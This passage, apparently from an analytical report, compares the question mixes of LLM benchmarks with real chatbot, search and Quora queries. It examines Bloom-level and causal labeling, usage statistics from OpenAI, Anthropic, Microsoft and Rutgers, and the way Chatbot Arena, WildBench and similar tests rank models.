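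Separating the three channels removes the ambiguity. Chatbot queries and Quora questions both reach each cutoff on Bloom's scale more often than the test questions do. Search queries reach it far less often than the test questions, except at the highest cutoff, where both shares are close to zero. The average of the three channels fits none of them. These results support the claim that chatbot queries rank higher on Bloom's scale than these six tests, but whether the same is true of natural questions in general depends on how many of them are searches.

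The researchers chose to take equal thirds from the three channels, and they don't present this split as an estimate of how often people use each one. If searches made up 60% of the collection and the other two channels 20% each, the share of questions at "analyse" or above would fall from 36% to 24%, slightly below the share in the tests. The search queries may also be unusually simple, because they come from Natural Questions and MS MARCO, which were filtered for questions with findable answers.

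### How far apart the profiles are

One number can summarise the difference between two profiles. With bₖ and uₖ as before, and Bloom's levels as the question types, it is

D = ½ Σ |bₖ − uₖ|

D is the share of test questions that would have to move to a different level for the two profiles to match. Halving the sum avoids counting each move twice, once at the level a question leaves and once at the level it joins. D is 28 percentage points for Quriosity as a whole, 30 for its Quora questions, 42 for its chatbot queries and 53 for its search queries. The whole set is closer to the tests than any of its three sources because search queries include more recall than the tests and the other sources include less, so the differences partly cancel. Search and chatbot queries differ more from each other, by 64 points, than either does from the tests.

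D also limits how much the wrong mix of questions can distort a score. If a model's accuracy is R points higher on its best level than on its worst, the distortion is at most D × R, which is zero if the model does equally well at every level. With the chatbot figure of 0.42 and a 20-point gap between the best and worst levels, the limit is 8.4 points.

Using that limit requires knowing the model's accuracy at every level, but only 5 of the 3,000 test questions belong to the "create" level, too few to measure accuracy there reliably. That level accounts for 38 of the 42 points of difference between the tests and chatbot queries. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly at each of the other five levels. Its share of acceptable replies to the chatbot queries could be anywhere from 56%, if it failed every creative request, to 94%, if it satisfied them all.

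Creative tasks are nearly absent from the test sets in large part because of which six Ceraolo and colleagues chose. None of them includes tasks that require writing an essay, a program or a plan. Replacing one of the six with 500 creative writing tasks would raise the share of "create" from 0.17% to about 17%, which is more than in Quriosity as a whole but less than half the share among chatbot queries.

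The questions differ even more in subject than in Bloom level. About 41% of the test questions are about the natural sciences, mathematics or logic, compared with 8% of Quriosity. Computing makes up 7% of the tests, 26% of Quriosity and 45% of the chatbot queries. Across the paper's eight subject areas, D is 44 points for the whole collection and 52 for the chatbot queries. These figures are rougher than those for Bloom levels. For health, the three channels average 13.9%, but the paper gives 10.9% for the whole collection and doesn't explain the discrepancy.

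GPT-4o-mini also classified each question by the asker's likely need. Leisure and creativity accounted for 14% of Quriosity and 0.4% of the tests. Career, social life, health and money together accounted for another 14% of Quriosity and 1.3% of the tests. Problem-solving was more common in the tests, at 25% compared with 15% in Quriosity, perhaps because the model counted school word problems as problem-solving.

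### Causal questions

Causal questions make up 42% of Quriosity and 23% of the six test sets. All of the difference comes from Quriosity's Quora and chatbot questions, since 22% of its search queries are causal.

The definition of "causal" behind these numbers is very broad. It covers "Why do apples fall?" but also a request for a restaurant recommendation, because the person wants the restaurant that will best cause some effect, such as eating healthily. The instructions also count questions about who founded or invented something, what a song means, how much an engineer earns, and what code would produce a given result. The WildChat user's request for a web page to split a bill would probably qualify.

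Few of these questions use causal language. Word-matching rules from earlier research picked out 15% of the questions labeled causal and 0.4% of the others. Ceraolo and colleagues take this as a sign of how varied the wording of real questions is, and varied wording surely explains part of the low match rate. Such rules can miss "win a grand slam without losing a set?", for example, because it has no question word. But the definition of a causal question also covers requests for restaurant tips, so it will include many questions that nobody would phrase in terms of cause and effect.

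Given the definition, the labels are fairly reliable. Two experts labeled 500 questions separately, discussed their disagreements, and agreed that 238 were causal. GPT-4 Turbo then scored an F1 of 88% on 100 fresh questions. Its figure of 42% causal may even be low, because on the experts' 500 questions it missed 15% of the causal ones, while only 7% of those it labeled causal were not causal.

Only 10% of the causal questions are at the "remember" level, compared with 57% of the rest, and the researchers infer that causal questions demand more thought. But part of this difference comes from the labeling instructions, which count "how to" questions as causal and also put them at Bloom's "apply" level, so "How do I care for raw denim?" gets both labels because of its first two words.

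In a small test reported in the paper, two people graded GPT-4o's replies to 50 randomly chosen causal questions on a scale from 0 to 5. The replies averaged 3.83 for achieving what the user wanted, 3.85 for being pleasant and satisfying to read, and 2.88 for efficiency, meaning the right amount of information. GPT-4o did well on questions that could be answered by looking something up. It did worse on predictions and personal decisions, where it tended to list factors to consider without engaging with the person. The test used the May 2024 version of the model, so the scores are now of historical interest only. They also don't show whether causal questions were especially hard for GPT-4o, because nobody graded its replies to other kinds of questions.

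### What happened to the questions before labeling

Before any labeling, GPT-3.5 shortened every natural question longer than 30 words. It was instructed to keep the main idea and told, "You can skip the details." The average question in Quriosity is 11 words long.

Search queries are already short, so shortening mostly affects the chatbot queries, and it may change their labels. If someone pastes in 40 lines of code and asks why the total is wrong, the question has one right answer. Shortened to "Why is my code producing the wrong total?", it could have dozens. A detailed request for a cover letter, however, remains open even when shortened. Shortening therefore probably makes the chatbot queries look more open than they were. The paper doesn't mention shortening the test questions, and some in GSM8K and GPQA are well over 30 words.

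The researchers also kept only the first question from each chatbot conversation, which removed follow-ups such as "make it shorter" and "it still doesn't work". Nobody knows how those messages would have changed the profile. Questions that weren't in English were dropped too. ShareGPT's compilers had already removed questions that ChatGPT refused to answer. WildChat's users lean technical, which helps explain why nearly half of the chatbot queries are about computing.

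Some of the apparent variety among the chatbot queries is repetition. When Ceraolo and colleagues grouped all 13,500 questions by similarity, one of the five groups consisted of 216 requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The examples they print are nearly identical, so a few people may have been reusing the same template. If all 216 came from chatbots and counted as "create", they would make up about one in eight of the chatbot queries at that level.

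Quriosity also contains questions that probably come from schoolwork. For example, one person asked what type of image forms when a 4 cm object stands 40 cm from a convex mirror with a radius of curvature of 20 cm. That person probably wanted the answer, which makes the question a natural query, but probably copied it from a teacher or a textbook.

### How reliable the levels are

People who sort questions by Bloom level often disagree. *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), for which two learning-science specialists labeled 207 university questions, notes that educators often dispute the levels' exact definitions. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The people who labeled questions for Quriosity reached a kappa of 0.69 with each other, in a version that gives partial credit for near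 misses. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.64 with the human labels. The model was thus not much worse than a second person, but a second person would have assigned many of the questions to different levels.

The errors are probably not spread evenly. In *From Memorization to Creation* (2026), a paper on teaching questions, several models identified "apply" questions more accurately than "analyse" and "create" questions. The claim that natural queries are more complex depends on those upper levels.

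Ceraolo and colleagues' instructions are unclear in places. The definition of "analyse" includes considering pros and cons, but one of the worked examples, on the advantages and disadvantages of renewable energy, is labelled "evaluate". A request for code with a specific goal counts as "apply", while a request for a website counts as "create". This second distinction matters a lot because so many chatbot queries are about computing. If a stricter reader moved half of the chatbot queries at "create" down to "apply", the gap between chatbot queries and the tests would drop from 42 points to 23.

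Many requests also involve several levels at once. One person in Quriosity wanted a short summary of the novel *Miss Peregrine's Home for Peculiar Children*, which requires recalling the plot, understanding what matters in it, and writing a new text. Other projects use different rules for such cases. The labeling model must pick the highest level that the question requires in *RouterArena* (2025), the lowest level that fully accounts for the task in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), and the most relevant level in *STEMVerse* (2026). The instructions for Quriosity contain no such rule. The same questions could therefore look simple in one paper and sophisticated in another, so comparisons are safest between sets that the same researchers labeled in the same way.

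### Other question sets sorted by level

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ScIRGen*, sorted several question sets that researchers use to test search systems. Like Ceraolo and colleagues, they found that MS MARCO and Natural Questions consist mostly of questions at the two lowest levels. In HotpotQA, a curated set whose questions require combining facts from more than one page, 97.4% of questions were at the lowest three levels. Questions were spread more evenly across the levels in FiQA, which has 648 questions about finance from real users, and in BRIGHT, which draws its questions from the Stack Exchange forums.

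This fits the split between channels in Quriosity. FiQA and Natural Questions both contain questions from people who wanted to know the answer, yet their profiles are very different. Genuine need is a poor guide to a question's level. It seems to matter more whether people expect a search engine to find a page or a person to think about their problem.

Lin and colleagues measure balance with an index, 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of questions at level k. The index is 0 when all questions are at one level and reaches its maximum of 0.83 when they are spread equally over six levels. They report 0.91 for their own dataset, which is impossible with six levels, so their other index values may also be unreliable. The index calculated from the percentages for Quriosity is 0.74 for the six tests, 0.78 for all natural questions, 0.79 for Quora, 0.77 for chatbots and 0.39 for search. Ceraolo and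 colleagues are right that their collection is more evenly spread than the tests, but the difference is small.

People who already know the answer don't necessarily write simple questions, either. *ExpertGenQA* (Shahgir, Lim and colleagues, 2025) used 147 questions from the FAQ sections of US railway safety documents, where experts had written both the questions and the answers. GPT-4o classified these questions fairly evenly across the levels, but put about 39% of the questions that another program had generated from templates under "remember". The experts were explaining rules to people who have to follow them, so they had reason to ask about awkward cases.

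A larger survey suggests that the shortage of creative tasks goes beyond the six benchmarks in the Quriosity comparison. In *From Remembering to Metacognition*, Zhang, Ying and colleagues (2025) labeled 23 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard expert questions) and several programming tests, and found that tasks labeled "create" were largely missing. But none of the 23 is a dedicated writing test, so the result describes exams, mathematics and code better than benchmarks in general.

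They report that their labels agreed with experts' more than 90% of the time, but they counted any label within one level of the expert's as correct. Someone who labeled all 3,000 test questions in the Quriosity comparison "understand", without reading them, would meet this generous standard 74% of the time, if GPT-4o-mini's labels are taken as the truth.

One of the paper's examples shows how a label can be wrong. A multiple-choice question describes a teacher who designed a new course and asks which role this demonstrates, with "constructor and developer of the curriculum" among the options. The labeling model chose "create" because designing a course is creative, but the person taking the test only has to recognise a description of what the teacher did.

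According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, 39.8% of students' prompts in Anthropic's own records of Claude use were at the "create" level, very close to the 38.2% for chatbots in Quriosity. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies drew on different users and labeling methods, and "analyse" accounted for 30.2% of the students' prompts but only 10% of Quriosity's chatbot queries. Still, creative requests were far more common among the chatbot prompts in both studies than in the six tests.

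### Level and difficulty

A higher-level question is not necessarily a harder one. Lin and colleagues tested 11 models on geoscience questions that a language model had generated from research papers and dataset descriptions. GPT-4 got 21% right at the "remember" level, 10% at "apply" and 27% at "evaluate". Ten of the 11 models did best at "evaluate", the second-highest level. Lin and colleagues suspect that the scoring is partly responsible, because wrong answers are harder to define when a question asks for a judgement. A second model decided whether each reply matched the reference answer, and it may have accepted a vague but sensible opinion more readily than a wrong number.

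## Records of ChatGPT use and what benchmarks cover

Quriosity can't show how often people make each kind of request, because it is divided into equal thirds. The companies that run chatbots can count requests directly, and they now publish some of the results. Earlier, researchers had to rely on conversations that users had chosen to share.

### ShareGPT and 2,911 research datasets

Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, compared ShareGPT conversations with the datasets language researchers were working on. They split about 51,000 conversations into 94,145 samples and had GPT-4 name the subject and task of each one in its own words. GPT-4 produced 13,783 task names, from email editing to dream analysis, and the researchers merged those that meant the same thing, such as "cooking tips" and "recipe suggestions". Three graduate students graded 100 of the task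 labels. They graded none incorrect, and the average was 1.76 out of 2, so about a quarter of the grades were "partly correct".

The datasets were 2,911 English text collections from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. More than two-thirds were for question answering or text classification (sorting texts into categories). Over 80% took their text from Wikipedia or the news. On ShareGPT, people most often wanted help with writing (21.3%) or code (19.9%), and nearly every request required a free-form reply.

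Another 23% of the ShareGPT requests fell under six tasks that Ouyang and colleagues consider neglected: analysis, evaluation, discussion, advice, planning and design. One user wanted a route for an upcoming drive from London to Nice in an electric car, with charging stops and at most five hours of driving a day. Another said their father called them names and had threatened to throw them out, and asked "should I be concerned?"

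Counting datasets is a rough way to find out what researchers test, because a dataset that nobody has opened in years counts as much as one that every developer reports results on. The categories are also hard to match. "Question answering" is a format and "advice" is a purpose, so the question about the father belongs to both.

### What people send to ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's own records from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time around 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, while Grounding Page's *How People Are Using ChatGPT* gives about 1.1 million. Sampling error would hardly affect the shares with either number, but errors in the labels could matter more.

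The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* outlines the procedure. Software removes personal details, a language model labels each message, and researchers can retrieve totals only for groups of at least 100 users. Nobody reads the messages. This protects users, but readers who doubt a number can't check the messages behind it.

Practical guidance, writing and information seeking together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice and tutoring, came to 29%, and programming to only 4.2%. The researchers also sorted messages by what the user was trying to do:

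- Asking (49%) means seeking information or advice.
- Doing (40%) means requesting a product, such as a letter, a plan or a program.
- Expressing (11%) covers the rest, mostly personal reflection and play.

"Asking" covers closed and open questions alike, from the height of Mount Everest to whether to leave a job.

OpenAI has since released monthly figures under the name OpenAI Signals. The October 2026 version covers a million consumer messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, labeled by a model given the same instructions as in the 2025 study. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the files. The table gives percentages of messages, with "everything else" calculated by subtraction.

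| | July 2024 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing | 34.1 | 21.4 |
| Practical guidance | 26.1 | 28.1 |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Images and other media | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Everything else | 24.3 | 37.1 |
| Work-related messages, on any topic | 51.6 | 32.2 |

"Everything else" includes looking things up, which Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, puts at about one message in five, roughly level with writing.

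A benchmark that exactly matched the topics of July 2024 would have been unrealistic by September 2026. D from the previous section, the share of questions that would have to move for two profiles to match, is at least 22 percentage points between the two columns. It could be higher, because "everything else" combines topics whose shares may have changed in opposite directions.

Part of the shift comes from a change in who uses ChatGPT. Adults aged 18 to 24 sent 39.3% of messages in July 2024 and 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. The fall in programming doesn't show that people want less code from AI, because OpenAI leaves its coding agent, Codex, out of Signals. It also leaves out business accounts and anyone who has opted out of having their data used for training.

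The two OpenAI releases give slightly different figures for the share of messages unrelated to work. According to Rijo, the 2025 study found that it was more than 70% by June 2025, while the Signals figure for September 2026 is 67.8%. Work use may have recovered a little, or the samples may differ, but a difference of two or three points between reports of this kind means little.

### Office software, Claude and agents

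People use M365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, quite differently from ChatGPT. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026. Almost 60% were requests for information or for changes to existing text, and text editing alone accounted for nearly a quarter of all use. Just over 2% were small talk or entertainment. The paper estimates that 82% to 89% of use was for work, compared with 27% for ChatGPT in the 2025 study.

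Their count is also incomplete, because it excludes educational institutions and some European data and covers only the chat window. It leaves out requests made directly in Outlook to summarise an email thread, for example, which may help explain why summarising, planning and meetings together made up only about 7% of prompts.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes Anthropic's findings on Claude use as similar to OpenAI's but with a stronger emphasis on coding. A test designed to match "what people ask chatbots" would therefore include much more code if it were based on Anthropic's records than on OpenAI's consumer messages.

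Some of the most demanding requests now go to agents, programs that can open files, run commands and work through a job in many steps. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Within OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. More than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week.

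Codex began as a tool for programmers, but OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual users who aren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Growth that large usually starts from a small number, and Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) notes that few individuals use Codex even now.

In the Codex sample Axios describes, 80.6% of individual users had made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one that would take more than eight hours. Johnston and colleagues found that the share with an eight-hour request had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. However, a model estimated the hours, and the figures count users rather than requests. A person who sent 200 short requests and one that would take more than eight hours would be among the 25.6%,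 so eight-hour jobs could still be a tiny part of what Codex does.

### Why no single record is "real use"

A weakness of company reports is that the company decides what to publish and may leave some uses out. *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes, for example, that recent company reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who objects that no independent source can corroborate the reports.

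Reuel and Shayne Longpre lead the AI Observatory, a public platform meant to fill the gap. It pools 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, which researchers collected with users' consent. About 5,000 people held these conversations between 2023 and 2025 with 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Researchers can use the platform to compare products, which they can't do with a single company's report.

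The pooled sample still isn't representative. Each person contributed about five conversations on average, and the overall mix depends on how many come from each of the seven datasets.

According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, develop their own questions about Claude use. The groups received aggregate findings rather than the conversations.

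The choice of categories can affect the results as much as the choice of users. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) compares studies in which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each matched conversations to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. Anthropic used its own groupings of O*NET tasks, while Microsoft and OpenAI used a list of broader work activities. A list of job tasks has no obvious category for conversations in which someone wants company. It can also lead to hobbies being counted as work, for example if the model classifying the conversations matches a question about pruning roses to a gardener's tasks.

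A stricter filter that kept only work-related messages would discard 68% of the ChatGPT messages from September 2026 and would probably change the most common use. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing is the most common use at work, whereas practical guidance has been the largest category among all messages since March 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), which announced the latest Signals data, concentrates on 165 work activities, although work now accounts for less than a third of messages.

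Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* now provides an independent US check on OpenAI's figures. A panel of 73,852 volunteers shared their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by adults, well over a hundred times as many as the AI Observatory has, but from only one country and one chatbot.

Even within this project, the share of health questions depends on the counting method. Health is the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, more than any of the other 27 subjects. The share is 22% in another of the project's reports, which used a classifier that checked every conversation for health content and counted emotional support as health. Emotional support makes up a fifth of those health conversations, so the share is still about 18% without it. Most of the difference probably comes from conversations that touch on health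 but are mainly about something else.

The next table sets four of the records side by side.

| Record | Whose requests | Period | Most common uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ouyang and colleagues | People who shared ChatGPT conversations | Up to 2023 | Writing 21%, code 20% |
| Rijo, from OpenAI data | Adults using ChatGPT as consumers | September 2026 | Practical guidance 28%, writing 21% |
| Counts and colleagues | Mostly office workers using M365 Copilot Chat | February 2026 | Finding information and reworking text, almost 60% together |
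| Rutgers University | US volunteers using ChatGPT | July 2025 to June 2026 | Health 10% |

The rows aren't fully comparable, because some researchers sorted by task and others by subject. If someone asks ChatGPT to word an email to a doctor, the message would fall under writing in OpenAI's labels and probably under health in the Rutgers labels. A test builder has to choose the users, the period and the categories before measuring the weights uₖ from the first section.

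### Six common uses, matched to benchmarks by hand

Before comparing proportions, someone has to decide whether a benchmark covers a given use. Miller and Tang (2025) decided this themselves in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*. From a study of 18,000 Danish workers, they took job tasks that ChatGPT seemed likely to speed up and sorted them into six capabilities: summarising, technical assistance, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text, and retrieving information. (Their paper gives the number of tasks as 21 in one place and 32 in another.) They then sorted the 100 most common tasks in Anthropic's records of Claude use into the same six capabilities. Those 100 tasks covered just over half of all prompts.

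Next they listed the benchmarks that developers report when they release a model and matched each to the capability it tests most directly. They rated the benchmarks on five criteria:

- Coherence: do the prompts resemble what a person would write, rather than a multiple-choice exam?
- Accuracy: is there a clear standard for a correct answer?
- Clarity: does the score reflect whether the reply is easy to understand?
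- Relevance: does the content cover the capability broadly, such as more than one programming language?
- Efficiency: does the score reflect the time or effort that the user saves?

They found suitable benchmarks for four of the six capabilities.

Even before any rating, the list of benchmarks is skewed toward programming and mathematics. Ten of the 19 benchmarks test one of these subjects, including GSM8K. Programming, mathematics and data analysis together account for 4.6% of consumer ChatGPT messages. No benchmark on the list is specifically about giving feedback on a user's draft, though such requests may appear in Chatbot Arena, where visitors can enter any prompt.

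Miller and Tang's standard for "covered" is fairly weak, because they picked the benchmark that fitted each capability best, and even that one may be poor. Their criteria also conflict. Requests that sound like a real user's often have no single right answer, so a benchmark that does well on coherence tends to do badly on accuracy, and someone has to decide which matters more.

The method also relies less on real use than the Claude data might suggest. To check that a capability applied to a task, Miller and Tang made up a prompt that a user might plausibly send. These prompts are testers' guesses about what users would ask, much like the questions that SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote. Because both of Miller and Tang's sources describe use in terms of job tasks, their six capabilities don't include personal advice or emotional support, which many people seek from ChatGPT.

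### Searching benchmarks for a stated use

*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to find the relevant items instead. The user types in a purpose, such as "writing programming functions", and GPT-5 mini writes three test items that suit it. The program turns these into lists of numbers, as in the learned retrieval that Lee and colleagues tested on Wikipedia, and finds the closest real items in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A model judge then removes items that are clearly off topic. The search takes about five seconds.

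To test how well this works, the researchers tried several kinds of purpose and had a model grade the relevance of the top 20 items for each. The table gives the share of items the model counted as relevant, and the same share when the program picked items at random before filtering.

| Kind of purpose | Example | Random items | BenchBrowser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topic | Law | 30% | 89% |
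| Skill | Creative writing | 31% | 84% |
| Application | Tips for winter gardening | 5% | 56% |

The scores for topics and skills are high partly because the model that judged relevance graded leniently. It could call an item partially relevant, and the researchers counted that as relevant because people can mean different things by the same purpose. As a result, almost a third of the randomly chosen items passed. A second model's grades correlated with the first's at 0.795, but two models can be lenient in the same way. Diddee and colleagues report that ten people who work with language models also graded items and found the retrieved ones relevant across a range of purposes.

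Applications are the closest of the three to what people use chatbots for, because the researchers derived them from Anthropic's collection of real uses of Claude. Nearly half of the items retrieved for applications were irrelevant, even by the lenient standard. The search may have missed good items, or the benchmarks may contain few. Diddee and colleagues suspect a shortage. As the program returns more items, precision does fall faster for applications than for topics and skills, as it would if there were a shortage, but the search results can't prove there is one.

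The tool is most convincing when two searches differ by one word. Changing "programming in Python" to "programming in Go" sharply reduces the number of available items. A company whose programmers write Go could see a model's high coding score and not realise that it mostly reflects its performance in Python.

Models can also rank differently on items about the same topic when the form of the question changes. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, includes multiple-choice questions on Hindu mythology. Some of the models that scored highest on them ranked near the bottom on items about the Hindu religion that involve continuing a text. Finding items on a topic therefore isn't enough to decide which model to use for it.

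A search by subject can also miss whether a benchmark tests conversation. Yan and colleagues point out that most widely used benchmarks consist of single exchanges, while users ask follow-up questions and change their goals. They cite research in which even the best models became less reliable when users refined their instructions over several turns. A benchmark could include many questions about winter gardening and still not test how a model responds when the user adds in a later message that the garden is on a roof.

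### Starting from jobs

Some benchmarks take their items from user queries, as Chatbot Arena does, or concentrate on one field, such as health. OpenAI based GDPval on paid work instead. Briefly's *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace* quotes the company's description of it as a test of "economically valuable, real-world tasks across 44 occupations". OpenAI argues that looking at what models can already do is the clearest way to understand AI's potential, and that such tests replace guesswork about future progress with evidence.

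There is a good case for basing a test on jobs rather than on a log of requests, because a log contains only what people have thought of asking. Counts and colleagues found that almost half of the work activities that consulting employees do were absent from M365 Copilot use. A test made from Copilot prompts would therefore leave out much of a consultant's job, including tasks a model might do well. The growth in eight-hour Codex requests is another reason to start from jobs, since a sample from the start of 2026 would have contained far fewer users making requests that long.

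But a test of paid work leaves out most of what consumers do with ChatGPT. It doesn't measure how well a model keeps a lonely person company, helps plan a family trip or comforts someone after an argument. Choosing tasks for their economic value also gives little weight to small requests that people make often, such as fixing the tone of an email.

Covering the right occupation doesn't make a benchmark's tasks match what people ask ChatGPT. In the Rutgers data, users ask a question in four out of five health conversations and ask ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%. A task drawn from a nurse's work comes from someone who knows which symptoms matter, while a person asking ChatGPT about a rash may leave out an important one.

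## Chatbot Arena and MixEval: do real queries change the ranking of models?

Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes instead of scoring them against reference answers. Visitors ask whatever they like and vote for the reply they prefer. If users' own requests suit different models than exam questions do, Arena's ranking should differ from the rankings on ordinary benchmarks. The rankings are nearly the same for models of widely different ability but diverge for models of similar ability, which are usually the ones people are choosing between.

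### From votes to a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees replies from two models side by side, labeled A and B. They can continue the conversation before voting for A, B or a tie, or rejecting both replies as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can vote for a model because of its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

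A simple count of wins would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a strength, ξ:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the best-fitting strengths differ by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If B also beats C in 60 of 100 votes, the two gaps add up to 0.81, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, even if no one has compared them directly. With dozens of models, a program searches for the strengths that make all the votes most probable.

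Arena publishes the strengths on the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. *MixEval* (Ni, Xue and colleagues, 2024) lists May 2024 scores of 1287 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1248 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. This 39-point lead means voters would prefer GPT-4o about 56% of the time.

Only the differences between Arena scores matter, so adding 100 points to every model's score would leave every prediction unchanged. An Arena score doesn't measure how well a model serves anyone, because the models could all be poor or all be excellent and have the same scores. Even if voters have become harder to please, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues, the ranking could stay the same.

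The size of the gap between two models also depends on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a version of GPT-4 compare answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 67% on writing poetry and 53% on recommending films. Using a version of GPT-4 as the judge may have helped GPT-4 a little. On a site where visitors asked only about films, the two models would have looked nearly equal, but no mix of these topics would have put Llama first, because GPT-4 was ahead on all of them.

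### Two fixed tests made from users' prompts

Collecting votes is slow. Ni and colleagues estimate that ranking one model on Arena would also cost about $2,900, at 5 cents a vote. Developers who want a quicker result can use a fixed set of users' prompts and have a model judge the responses instead of voters.

Arena-Hard has 500 prompts from Arena, selected for qualities such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) has 1,024 tasks from WildChat. The researchers kept only English conversations of at most five exchanges, and only the last one from each device so that heavy users couldn't dominate. Three models rated the difficulty of each task, and the researchers dropped the tasks that all three rated easy. They then sampled from the rest to keep the proportions of writing, coding and other tasks close to WildChat's, and human reviewers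 removed requests that made no sense.

One WildBench user asked for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some ancient Indian history. For each task, the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gets a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether the essay is long enough and whether it includes the Indian references. It then either scores the reply from 1 to 10 or compares it with replies from three other models.

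Coding and debugging make up over 57% of Arena-Hard, while no category makes up half of WildBench. In a third test, AlpacaEval, more than half of the 805 tasks are requests for information and only 6% involve code. Lin and colleagues compared all three tests with Arena's ranking for hard English prompts, using the 14 models that had scores on all four.

| Test | Mix of tasks | Rank correlation with Arena |
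| --- | --- | --- |
| WildBench, marks from 1 to 10 | Close to WildChat's | 0.943 |
| WildBench, comparisons | Close to WildChat's | 0.974 |
| Arena-Hard | Mostly coding | 0.965 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | Mostly seeking information | 0.960 |

The mix of tasks made almost no difference to the order of these 14 models. In their summary, Lin and colleagues emphasise a comparison that looks better for WildBench. Its scores correlate with Arena's at 0.95 or 0.98, while Arena-Hard's correlate with Arena's at 0.91. That comparison uses a different kind of correlation and only the top six models, which are too few to show much. They also tuned one of WildBench's rules to match Arena as closely as possible. The rule turns a narrow win into a tie if the winning reply is more than 500 characters longer.

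One pair of models did change places. Llama-3-8B-SimPO, a model with 8 billion parameters, beat the much larger Llama-3-70B by 44.7 to 34.4 on AlpacaEval, but the larger model led on WildBench. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and its instructions to the judge. On WildBench, the small model did about as well as the large one on information-seeking and creative writing tasks, and worse overall. But a different mix of tasks can reverse the ranking of two models only if each is better at some of them, as with models A and B in the first section. If the small model only matched the large one on its best tasks, the judging must have helped it too.

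### Who votes, and for what

Chiang and colleagues expected most of Arena's visitors to be hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. Ni and colleagues later mapped the topics of Arena's prompts and found them more technical than the topics in ShareGPT or in questions from the wider web. Arena-Hard's topics were even more technical.

Many visitors to the Arena site come to test the models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the site's log, are shorter than WildChat's and include more edge cases and badly defined tasks. A typical Arena question is how many r's there are in "strawberry". The user who typed it already knew the answer, so it is like a curated question even though it came from a user.

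*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users with typical queries find the replies, not how well models do long tasks with real consequences. The point about long tasks is sound, since conversations in Chiang and colleagues' data averaged only 1.3 exchanges. But some people want a test to cover typical queries, and for them the bigger problem is that Arena's users aren't typical.

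Persuasive replies are more likely to beat correct ones when people vote carelessly. Surge AI, a company that sells human feedback to AI developers, examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters preferred a reply that made up a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that casual voters are worse than paid ones.

Chiang and colleagues got a better result when they asked graduate students to judge 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and each of two weaker models. The students, who looked up facts before choosing, agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. They agreed with each other 79% of the time for one pair of models and 90% for the other.

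These figures are less reassuring than they look. GPT-4 Turbo won most of the battles, so the voters and students would often have agreed by chance. If both groups had chosen winners at random, but picked GPT-4 Turbo as often as they actually did, they would have agreed 67% to 75% of the time, excluding ties. The newer votes that Surge AI examined probably involved closer contests, where agreement is harder.

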